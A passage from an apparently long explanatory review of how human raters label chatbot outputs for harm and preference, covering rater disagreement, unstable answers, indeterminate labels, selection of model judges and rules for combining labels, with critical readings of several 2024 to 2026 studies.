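Part of the disagreement about prompts came from how raters used the scale. Their median scores for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Each rater also gave her highest scores to the categories closest to her own disability.

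The two raters disagreed more often on the responses, labelling 143 of them (27%) differently. The published rates imply that both raters called 67 responses harmful and 315 safe. So when one rater called a response harmful, the other agreed only about 48% of the time, which is close to the rate in the example where harm was rare.

A fifth rater, an expert in provoking model failures, settled the 143 disputes by calling 57 responses harmful and 86 safe. That made 40% of the disputed responses harmful, compared with 17.5% of those the other raters had agreed on. Including the disputed responses raised the overall harm rate to 23.6%. A developer who had dropped them as unreliable would have made the chatbots look safer.

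The 23.6% harm rate depends heavily on the fifth rater. Calling every disputed response safe would have given 12.8%, and calling them all harmful would have given 40.0%. The fifth rater had no personal experience of disability and, according to Kim and colleagues, flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category. The three chatbots ranked in the same order with and without the disputed responses.

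Kappa was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18). Erasure means ignoring a disability where it matters. Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people themselves disagree about what counts as harm in these categories. They argue that vague instructions can't be the cause of the low agreement, because the same instructions produced good agreement about physical harm.

That argument is weak, since instructions can be clear about physical harm and vague about pity. Kappa may also exaggerate the problem. Raters disagreed most often about denial of rights and about advice on identity, at 33% of responses each, but neither category had the lowest kappa. Pity and erasure may have had lower kappas partly because most responses in those categories received the same label. With only 33 responses about pity, a few different answers could change its kappa a lot.

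### Six sources of disagreement

An agreement statistic doesn't show why raters disagreed. Harvey and colleagues attribute labelling problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity, and point out that problems that look alike in the labels often need different remedies. The table divides the causes slightly differently and applies them to the two responses about wine and a sleeping tablet.

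| Source | Example | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater means to choose A but clicks B | She corrects herself when she sees the item again |
| Unclear instructions | The guide doesn't say whether a referral to a pharmacist counts as helpful | Raters ask about the same point, and agree on new items once the guide settles it |
| Missing context | The item doesn't say which sleeping tablet the user takes | Raters choose "can't tell" if they may, and agree once they have the fact |
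| Different readings of the construct | One rater takes "harmful" to include a failure to warn, and another doesn't | Each is consistent, but they explain the word differently and agree when the question spells out one meaning |
| Different values | Two raters agree that A is more helpful and B less risky, but prefer different responses | They agree on the narrower questions, and still differ overall after discussing the item |
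| No opinion | A rater doesn't care which of two greetings is better | Her answer changes at random when she sees the item again, and she chooses "no preference" if she may |

One rater may also see several answers as defensible, in which case her choice can change although she understands the item perfectly well.

Clearer instructions can make raters agree by overriding what they think. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a label few viewers would have accepted. A developer who rewrites a labelling guide should therefore check both that raters agree and that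 they still find the labels sensible.

Repeating items helps to separate slips and missing opinions from the other sources of disagreement. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Where the original preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. In the other 46 comparisons, they did so 34 times (73.9%).

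Raters were much more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This is a lenient test, because two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but random raters would be unlikely to pass it on every pair.

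The same raters agreed with one another only moderately, with correlations of 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Raters who are consistent individually but differ from each other probably have different ideas of what "similar in meaning" covers. A clearer question might reduce that disagreement, but collecting more repeat ratings wouldn't.

Differences in values are harder to establish, and a rater's background predicts them poorly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. On average, people with more experience of online abuse gave slightly higher ratings, and more educated people gave slightly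 lower ones.

### Causes of split preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two public datasets of comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each rated by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people, who scored each response from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels and restored those items.

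Preferences counted as diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

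The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten types. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
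| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of what the chatbot can do | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater error. The table makes it hard to dismiss disagreement as carelessness. One request in the data was simply to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one response, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. A rater could reasonably prefer either, depending on what she thought the user wanted.

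But the researchers inferred these causes from the text of the responses, without asking the raters. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so it is easy to cite length as the cause of a disagreement. A rater with no settled view about length, who picks the longer response one day and the shorter one the next, would produce the same data. Three of the researchers also independently sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the exact set of causes was only moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The taxonomy is good evidence of how disputed responses differ, but weaker evidence of why raters chose as they did.

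### Inferring each rater's rules from her labels

Asking raters for their reasons takes time, and people often misreport how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead try to infer each rater's working policy from their labels.

One method for comparing raters starts with a list of concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition. A language model marks which concepts each text contains. The method then fits a small set of rules to predict each rater's labels. Each rule labels a text unsafe if it contains a certain combination of concepts, and a text counts as safe if no rule applies. Because every rater's rules use the same concepts, a developer can list the rules that one rater seems to follow and another doesn't.

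To test whether the method recovers known differences, the researchers told one copy of a model judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the method inferred rules about drugs for the first copy and rules about weapons for the second.

Predicting ordinary judgements was harder. The rules matched the labels of five model judges 71% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 76% to 80% on another. They caught only 47% to 78% of the unsafe labels, depending on the judge and dataset, so the lack of a rule about something is weak evidence that it doesn't affect a judge's labels.

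Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people. Using the labelled chatbot conversations in DICES-350, which Pandita and colleagues also used, they compared each person's inferred rules with rules inferred from experts' labels and found three recurring differences.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. The task was to judge the chatbot's response, so the researchers treat this as a misunderstanding that better instructions could fix.

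Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. In a third pattern, raters labelled the chatbot's follow-up questions about harmful topics as unsafe because they invite the user to continue. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them, and the researchers accept that the raters' view had some merit.

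Ratings also differed by age group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The inferred rules linked the millennials' objection to a combination of false claims, a kind tone and a change of subject.

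The method narrows down what raters disagree about, but the researchers still have to work out why. A rater who marks a conversation as harmful because of the user's remarks may have misread the task, or may believe that a friendly reply to a hateful remark is itself harmful. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and different values overlap, because anyone who clarifies a safety rule has to choose between views of harm. Asking a few raters about the specific rule would take far less work than collecting reasons for every label.

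Like a rubric, the inferred rules miss anything that isn't on the list of concepts, and that list mostly covers what a text contains rather than what it leaves out.

### Answers without a settled opinion

A rater may answer a question she has no opinion about. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Bijean Ghafouri and three colleagues, argues that the same thing happens when people rate chatbots.

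The paper also discusses constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Someone may react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although they mean the same thing. People may also choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher rating. This could explain some of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons that Dsouza and Kovatchev found among their students. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information because it reflects a consideration that matters to the rater.

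Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies during conversations, and PluriHarms, Li and colleagues' set of 150 prompts with harm ratings. They compared pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

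Both figures need qualification. The chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the other 71, the rater may have had a good reason to prefer one reply. An appendix also reports that 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the first PRISM result. If the larger set matched prompts without matching replies, many of its "inconsistencies" would be ordinary judgements that one reply was better than another.

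The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers considered the prompts equivalent in only three of these pairs. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. By the appendix's definitions, 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are cases in which a rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt the researchers had expected people to rate as more harmful.

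In the three equivalent pairs, which provide a fairer test, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Even these pairs may not be truly equivalent, since one researcher decided which prompts were. The average score for the reactor request fell by 15 points when the wording changed from raising reactivity quickly to maximising power output. Raters may have taken the second wording to describe a less sinister aim.

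### The 44 repeated items

For their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases in which a PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted the remaining 44 cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
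| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

These examples show convincingly that people sometimes give very different scores to identical text, but not how often this happens. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that the cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among raters' answers overall. The sample may be even smaller than it looks, since three scores for one greeting can form three pairs.

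The researchers used their own judgement to categorise each case, asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They present the close link between type of content and classification as support for their categories, but this is weak support because they had used the content to classify the cases.

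A careless click would also explain a score of 10 for a friendly greeting. The context might too, because PRISM's raters scored each reply as part of a whole conversation. A rater who has already asked a question may reasonably score a greeting lower than one who has just arrived. The researchers would need the raters' explanations, or repeat ratings with a no-preference option, to separate these possibilities.

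### Whether inconsistent raters change the harm labels

The paper's most consequential claim is that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. That dataset contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency indirectly. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if she had rated the same number of prompts drawn at random from the whole set

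A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within the theme vary as much as her scores in general. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, which suggests their judgements had some structure. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the rest. The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of five raters, counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the majority verdicts from different pools of raters.

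The 18.6% seems too high for the claim it supports. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the groups contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they contained only the less consistent ones. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts, removing inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts. Adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure but includes changes from removing the more consistent raters.

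The rate would probably also be lower in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, on which majority votes are easy to overturn. Of their prompts, 64% were at the three middle levels of an 11-level scale of intended harm.

The scale's upper limit can also distort the ratio. A rater who gives high scores has little room to vary, because she can't go above 100. Dividing by her own general variance corrects for this if the limit squeezes all her scores equally, but not if it affects some themes more than others.

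Suppose a rater scores five prompts about weapons 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder prompts about privacy 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A stricter rater sees the same differences but adds 40 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100. Her weapons scores become 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio for weapons is 0.27 for the first rater and 0.04 for the stricter one, although neither answered at random. For privacy, the ratio is 0.27 for the first rater and 0.48 for the stricter one. Whether strict raters look more consistent overall therefore depends on how many themes lie near the top of the scale. The paper's correction doesn't rule out this effect. Repeating the analysis using only prompts that people score near the middle of the scale would be a useful check.

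A more serious problem is that the ratio compares scores for different prompts, which may deserve different scores. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who calls every prompt about drugs very harmful gets a ratio near 0, while one who separates a question about drug policy from a request for a recipe gets a much higher ratio and a lower average harm score. She would be classed as inconsistent because she noticed the difference. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from raters like her, and removing them would make the labels worse.

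### Replies to critics

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that unstable answers average out over many raters. They reply that averaging removes random error but not a shared reaction to wording, and that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. The point about wording is sound, and the reactor prompts illustrate it. The claim about lower scores is much less secure because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

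Another objection is that more elaborate statistical models, with separate parameters for each rater and item, could account for the inconsistency. The paper acknowledges such models but argues that the sources of inconsistency need different treatment. An answer that expresses no opinion should count for little or nothing, while a constructed preference may be informative as long as the wording stays the same. A model that treats both as noise can't weight them differently.

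Inattention is also unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency. The researchers say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and give steady answers on clear items, and that it varies with wording and content. But attention does lapse on individual items, and four of their 44 cases look like careless reading.

They argue that people's judgements still shape safety training, personalisation and evaluation, despite the suggestion that human feedback will matter less as developers turn to automatic rewards. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in commercial data, or whether filtering raters by consistency produces better reward models.

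The last objection is cost. The researchers recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of her items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 labels raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this is enough only to catch severe problems. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, her measured consistency is 80%, with a standard error of about 9 points. A developer could use that to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters.

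## Items with more than one defensible label

A rater may change her answer when she sees an item again because she finds both yes and no reasonable but the form allows only one. Suppose the question is whether response B, the referral to a pharmacist, is harmful. She could answer no because B gives no bad advice, or yes because the user may drink the wine before reaching a pharmacist.

An item has rating indeterminacy when more than one label is defensible. The labels a rater finds defensible for an item make up her response set, which is {yes, no} if she accepts both answers. Indeterminacy differs from disagreement because it can arise within a single rater. Two raters may disagree even though each accepts only one answer. They may also both answer no while thinking yes equally reasonable, and an agreement statistic would not show this indeterminacy.

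### Ambiguity and vagueness

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) traces indeterminacy to ambiguity and vagueness. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify one interpretation, and vague if it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. A workshop abstract of the same work gives a speaker's unclear intent as an example of ambiguity, and reliance on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype" as an example of vagueness.

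The wine example has both problems. The user asks about this evening but doesn't say whether she will take her tablet tonight. If she will, response B withholds an urgent warning, but if she won't, the referral does little harm. One more fact about the user would resolve this ambiguity.

Now suppose the user says she will take the tablet at 11 pm, after the wine. Raters still have to decide how much a missing warning must raise the risk before the response counts as harmful. Perhaps one user in ten would drink without asking a pharmacist, or perhaps one in a thousand. This is vagueness, and raters could not find the threshold by learning more about the user.

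*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for terms with several distinct meanings. "Harmful", for example, could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Each meaning can also be vague. Raters who agree to consider only emotional harm may still be unsure whether a particular remark causes it. To reduce indeterminacy, a developer therefore needs to know whether raters lack a fact, a definition or a cutoff.

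### What a forced choice hides

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) models how raters get from a response set to a single answer. An earlier version circulated as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both. Let θ be the shares of raters who hold each set, and O the shares who answer yes and no in a forced choice. The model is

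O = F × θ

where F is a matrix of probabilities that describes how raters pick an option from their response set. Someone who accepts only yes always answers yes, and someone who accepts only no always answers no. If raters who accept both answer yes with probability f, then

share answering yes = share accepting only yes + f × share accepting both

The model uses the same f for every rater who judges an item. This is a simplification, because a cautious rater may answer "harmful" whenever she is in doubt. A fuller version also allows for raters who overlook a defensible option or mistakenly accept an indefensible one.

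Raters judge whether the response in each of two invented items is harmful. On item 2, five in six of the raters who accept both answers choose "no", so f, the share of them who choose "yes", is 1/6.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only yes | 50% | 40% |
| Accept only no | 50% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 60% |
| Answer yes in a forced choice | 50% | 40% + 1/6 × 60% = 50% |
| Find yes defensible | 50% | 100% |
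| Find no defensible | 50% | 60% |

Items 1 and 2 produce identical forced-choice data, although half the raters reject "harmful" for item 1 and none reject it for item 2. Asking a thousand raters wouldn't distinguish the items, because both would still come out near 50%. Storing the shares as a soft label, instead of the majority answer, wouldn't distinguish them either.

Even a developer who knew f could not tell the items apart. An f of 1/6 also fits item 1, where f makes no difference because nobody accepts both answers. It also fits many mixtures in between, such as 45% accepting only yes, 25% only no and 30% both.

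Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer can recover θ from O only if every response set has its own answer option, even if raters make no mistakes. The proof uses the columns of F, each of which gives the chances of answering yes and no for one response set. The columns are (1, 0) for "only yes", (0, 1) for "only no", and (f, 1 − f) for "both". The last is a weighted average of the other two, so a group of raters who accept both answers produces the same data as some mixture of raters who accept only one, and no calculation can tell the two groups apart.

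Now suppose the form includes the option "both answers are defensible", and raters always choose it when it applies. Their answers then give θ directly: 50%, 50% and 0% for item 1, and 40%, 0% and 60% for item 2.

The difference matters when a developer acts on the labels. If she blocked any response that at least 60% of raters could defend calling harmful, she would block item 2 and allow item 1. Guerdan and colleagues leave the cutoff to the developer as a policy decision.

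Response sets also don't record which of the acceptable answers a rater prefers. Most of the raters who accepted both answers for item 2 leaned towards no, but their response sets don't show this. A developer who wants to know which answer raters think is best still needs to ask them to choose one.

### Choosing a model judge

Developers often pick the model judge whose answers best match people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example like the following. The percentages for a judge come from asking it the same question many times.

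| | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Answer yes in a forced choice | Find yes defensible | Find no defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Judge W has exactly the same response sets as people, but it answers yes when it accepts both, while people answer no. Judge Z has very different response sets, yet its forced choices match people's perfectly, so a developer who compares forced choices will pick Z. (The earlier draft puts the last figure for Judge Z at 60%, which doesn't fit its other numbers. With the correct 100%, Z is an even worse choice.)

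Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including rating the toxicity of online comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and assessing the fluency and factual accuracy of summaries. They chose judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each chosen judge could decide which outputs to block and estimate the share of outputs with a property such as toxicity. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

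That figure is the worst case. In the draft's results, on one of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, choosing by kappa gave the same judge as directly testing the judges' estimates. But on the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one measure of forced-choice agreement, and choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. In another example, from notes published with the team's code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came only fourth by the standard method. All these judges are old models by late 2026, so the gaps between current ones may be larger or smaller.

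The researchers observed the models' response sets but simulated the human ones, because the existing human datasets contained only forced choices. They prompted each model both to choose one option and to choose every reasonable option, and sampled its answers ten times per item. For the human data, they assumed that some share of the people who gave the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They called this share β and repeated the analysis with different values.

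Those values came from the range measured in the models, which differed widely. For the fluency of summaries, the models' β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. This is good evidence that models differ in how they resolve indeterminacy, but it doesn't show where people fall in that range. A separate simulation with 50 artificial judges supports the proposed mechanism. Selecting judges by forced-choice agreement yielded good ones when people and judges tended to resolve indeterminacy in the same direction, and poor ones when they tended to resolve it in opposite directions.

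The comparison also favours response sets by design, because the researchers used them to define the right blocking decisions and the true share of toxic outputs. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement were therefore tested against a different target from the one used to choose them. The result matters most to developers who care whether a label is defensible, and those who only want to predict people's forced choices have less reason to change methods.

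### Recording indeterminacy or removing it

A developer can let raters report that several labels are defensible, or can change the item or the instructions so that fewer are.

| Remedy | In the wine example |
|---|---|
| "Both defensible" option | "Is response B harmful?" Yes, no, or both answers are defensible |
| Response set | "How helpful is response B, from 1 to 5?" Tick every rating you could defend |
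| Tie option | "Which response is better?" A, B, or neither |
| "Can't tell" option | "Is response B harmful?" Yes, no, or can't tell without more information |
| More context | The user says that she will take the tablet at 11 pm |
| Sharper rule | The instructions say that leaving out a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs counts as harmful |

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option for indeterminate cases whenever possible. This works well for yes-or-no questions, but a 5-point scale has 31 possible response sets, too many to list as options. Raters can tick several boxes instead, but the developer then needs many raters to estimate how common each combination is. The researchers had 5-point ratings from only eight people per summary, so they merged the scale into two values.

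Comparison tasks may need a clearly defined tie option, because raters may choose "neither" for different reasons. Two responses may be equally good, or each may be better under a different reading of the prompt, like the two answers to the request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. Moving the scores of tied responses closer together, as Lian and colleagues did for videos, makes sense when the responses are equally good, but less so when one of them is clearly wrong for any given user, depending on what that user meant. A developer can separate these cases by offering raters both "equally good" and "depends on what the user meant" as options.

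A "can't tell" answer shows the developer that facts are missing but doesn't record which labels remain defensible. It is also easy to lose if categories are merged later. Guerdan and colleagues' version of the toxicity data puts "no" and "unsure" in a single category, so a comment that raters couldn't judge looks as harmless as one they all judged non-toxic.

Adding context can resolve ambiguity, but it also creates a different item. If only the raters know that the user would take her tablet at 11 pm, they will judge response B by information the chatbot didn't have. It may be better to ask raters a different question about the original item, such as whether the chatbot should have asked about her plans. Context that the chatbot had but the raters didn't, such as an earlier message, is safer to add.

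A sharper rule reduces vagueness, but somebody has to decide where the line goes, which can be a choice between values.

Developers can choose a different remedy for different items. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used a first round of judgements to measure ambiguity and disagreement separately for each item. They then added context or had raters deliberate, depending on the item's main source of uncertainty. They tested this on judgements of how similar pairs of words are and how toxic online comments are. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments, while disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%. Part of these reductions may be regression to the mean, because items chosen for extreme first measurements tend to look less extreme when measured again. In a simulation, treating every item the same way reduced one kind of uncertainty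 on average but increased the other, while the targeted method reduced both.

Some teams drop indeterminate items. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, removed scenarios with no clear user request and a few items with several defensible labels. This makes the remaining labels easier to interpret, but real users will still send unclear requests.

### Repairing forced-choice data

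A developer who already has forced-choice labels can ask raters to relabel a small sample in two ways, by choosing one option and by choosing every option they would accept. The notes with the code suggest that about 100 items labelled both ways are enough to estimate how often people who chose one option would also have accepted another. The developer can then use this estimate to correct the rest of the data. In the experiments, judges chosen with this correction did almost as well as judges chosen with complete response sets.

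However, the correction applies one average to every item, so it can be wrong for all of them. None of the raters who answered no on item 1 would also have accepted yes, while all of those who answered no on item 2 would have. The average is one half, so the corrected share of raters who find yes defensible is 75% for both items (50% + 0.5 × 50%), when the true shares are 50% and 100%. The correction gives the right average across the two items but doesn't distinguish between them. The experiments couldn't reveal this weakness because the researchers had simulated human response sets with a single β for all the items in a task.

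If developers can't collect new labels, the notes recommend comparing the full distributions of answers from people and judges, rather than their majority labels. The recommended metric is Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In the draft's experiments, choosing judges with a related measure worked nearly as well as choosing them with response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. At higher values of β, the lost information mattered more.

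### Overuse, underuse and extra time

Raters could use a "both are defensible" option to avoid making a decision. Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing a choice only hides uncertainty. That is true of raters who see a case for both answers, but not of those who click the easiest option. A developer can detect overuse by including some items with an obvious answer. A rater who says that both labels are defensible for workable instructions on poisoning a dog probably isn't reading carefully or has misunderstood the option. Asking raters who choose the option to briefly justify each label would discourage overuse, though it takes longer.

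Raters may also use such options too little. In *GEB-Bench* (2026), a test of recognising abstract structures in images, stories and mathematical statements, raters could choose one label or several, or say that no label fit or that the evidence was insufficient. In most judgements, they hadn't seen the researchers' intended label. In these cases, they chose it alone 86.1% of the time and together with other labels only 0.9% of the time. But they could see models' predictions throughout, which may have steered them towards a single answer. Questions about harm may also leave more room for doubt.

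The layout of the form can also lead to underuse. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites survey research finding that people asked to tick everything that applies tend to pick the first plausible option and think less about the rest. To avoid this, the study asked people identifying digits in images to answer yes, no or unsure for each digit from 0 to 9. For response B, this would mean asking "Would you accept 'harmful' as a label?" and "Would you accept 'not harmful'?" The method is practical for two labels but less so for ten, which would require ten answers per item.

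It is uncertain how much time richer answers take. Guerdan and colleagues didn't time raters, but they expect response sets to slow them down when there are many options. They think simple questions may become easier, because raters no longer have to choose between answers they find equally reasonable. Any added time matters less when the item itself takes long to read.

The benefit could outweigh the extra time. In the simulation with artificial judges, one rating per item on a question with an option for every response set led to judges as good as those chosen using three ratings per item on a question that lacked some of those options. The researchers warn that one to three ratings per item are generally too few to choose a judge well, so this result doesn't mean that one rating is enough.

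They also argue that hurried, noisy response sets are good enough for ranking judges, though not for measuring how well any one judge performs. The simulation supports this only under the favourable assumption that judges differ from people in random ways unrelated to the raters' mistakes. If hurried raters tend to overlook the case for "harmful" and one judge overlooks it too, that judge will seem better than it is.

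## Combining several raters' labels

Raters can give different answers, but most training methods and test scores need one value per item. A combining rule produces that value from their answers. Suppose five raters judge the third response in the wine example, which warned against alcohol but added that one small glass is fine. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), they rate it 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

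| Rule | Value stored | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (here, the most common rating) | 1 | One rating is correct, and raters choose it more often than any other |
| Mean | 2.4 | The steps of the scale are equal, and all raters use them alike |
| Most severe label | 5 | Missing a harm costs far more than a false alarm |
| Soft label | 1: 40%, 2: 20%, 3: 20%, 5: 20% | The raters are a fair sample of the people whose views matter |

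If the developer blocks every response rated 3 or higher, this one passes under majority vote or the mean but is blocked under the most severe label. The soft label shows that 40% of raters gave it at least a 3, but the developer still has to decide whether 40% is enough to block it.

Majority vote works well when raters are usually right and make unrelated mistakes. If each of five raters labels a response correctly 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if a response is dangerous in a subtle way and each rater has only a 40% chance of noticing, the majority notices 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that percentage further.

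Using the most severe label any rater gave makes the result depend on how many people rate the item. If each rater independently flags 5% of harmless responses by mistake, a harmless response has a 23% chance of being flagged by at least one rater when five people rate it, and a 64% chance when twenty do.

A less extreme rule adjusts the mean for the spread of the ratings. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to choose among a chatbot's candidate responses. It subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each candidate's mean satisfaction score, so a response that some people love and others hate can lose to one that most people find fairly good. For harm ratings, the developer would add that multiple instead. The five ratings above have a standard deviation of 1.5, so a multiple of 1 gives a score of 3.9.

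Zou and colleagues justify the penalty partly by arguing that a mean is harder to estimate when ratings are spread out. That uncertainty shrinks as more people rate the response, but real disagreement remains however many people rate it. A developer who wants to protect the people who dislike a response should therefore keep the penalty even with hundreds of ratings.

In expert adjudication, an expert settles the disputed items. This assumes that the expert knows better than the raters, which is reasonable for a pharmacist judging drug interactions but less so for the fifth rater in *DisaBench*, who had no experience of disability.

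A developer can also keep the labels separate and train a model to predict how each rater or group would label an item. This requires many labels from each rater or group. The developer then combines the predictions when using the model, and can combine them differently for each product. For example, a children's app might follow the strictest group's prediction.

### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

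Some raters are more careful than others, and their answers should arguably count for more. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. It estimates the raters' error rates and the correct labels together, without knowing either in advance:

1. For each item, start with the share of raters who chose each label, and treat these shares as the probabilities that each label is correct.
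2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each label is, and how often each rater says "harmful" when the correct label is "harmful" and when it is "harmless".
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probabilities for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that an item is harmful is proportional to

share of items that are harmful × chance of rater 1's answer if harmful × chance of rater 2's answer if harmful × …

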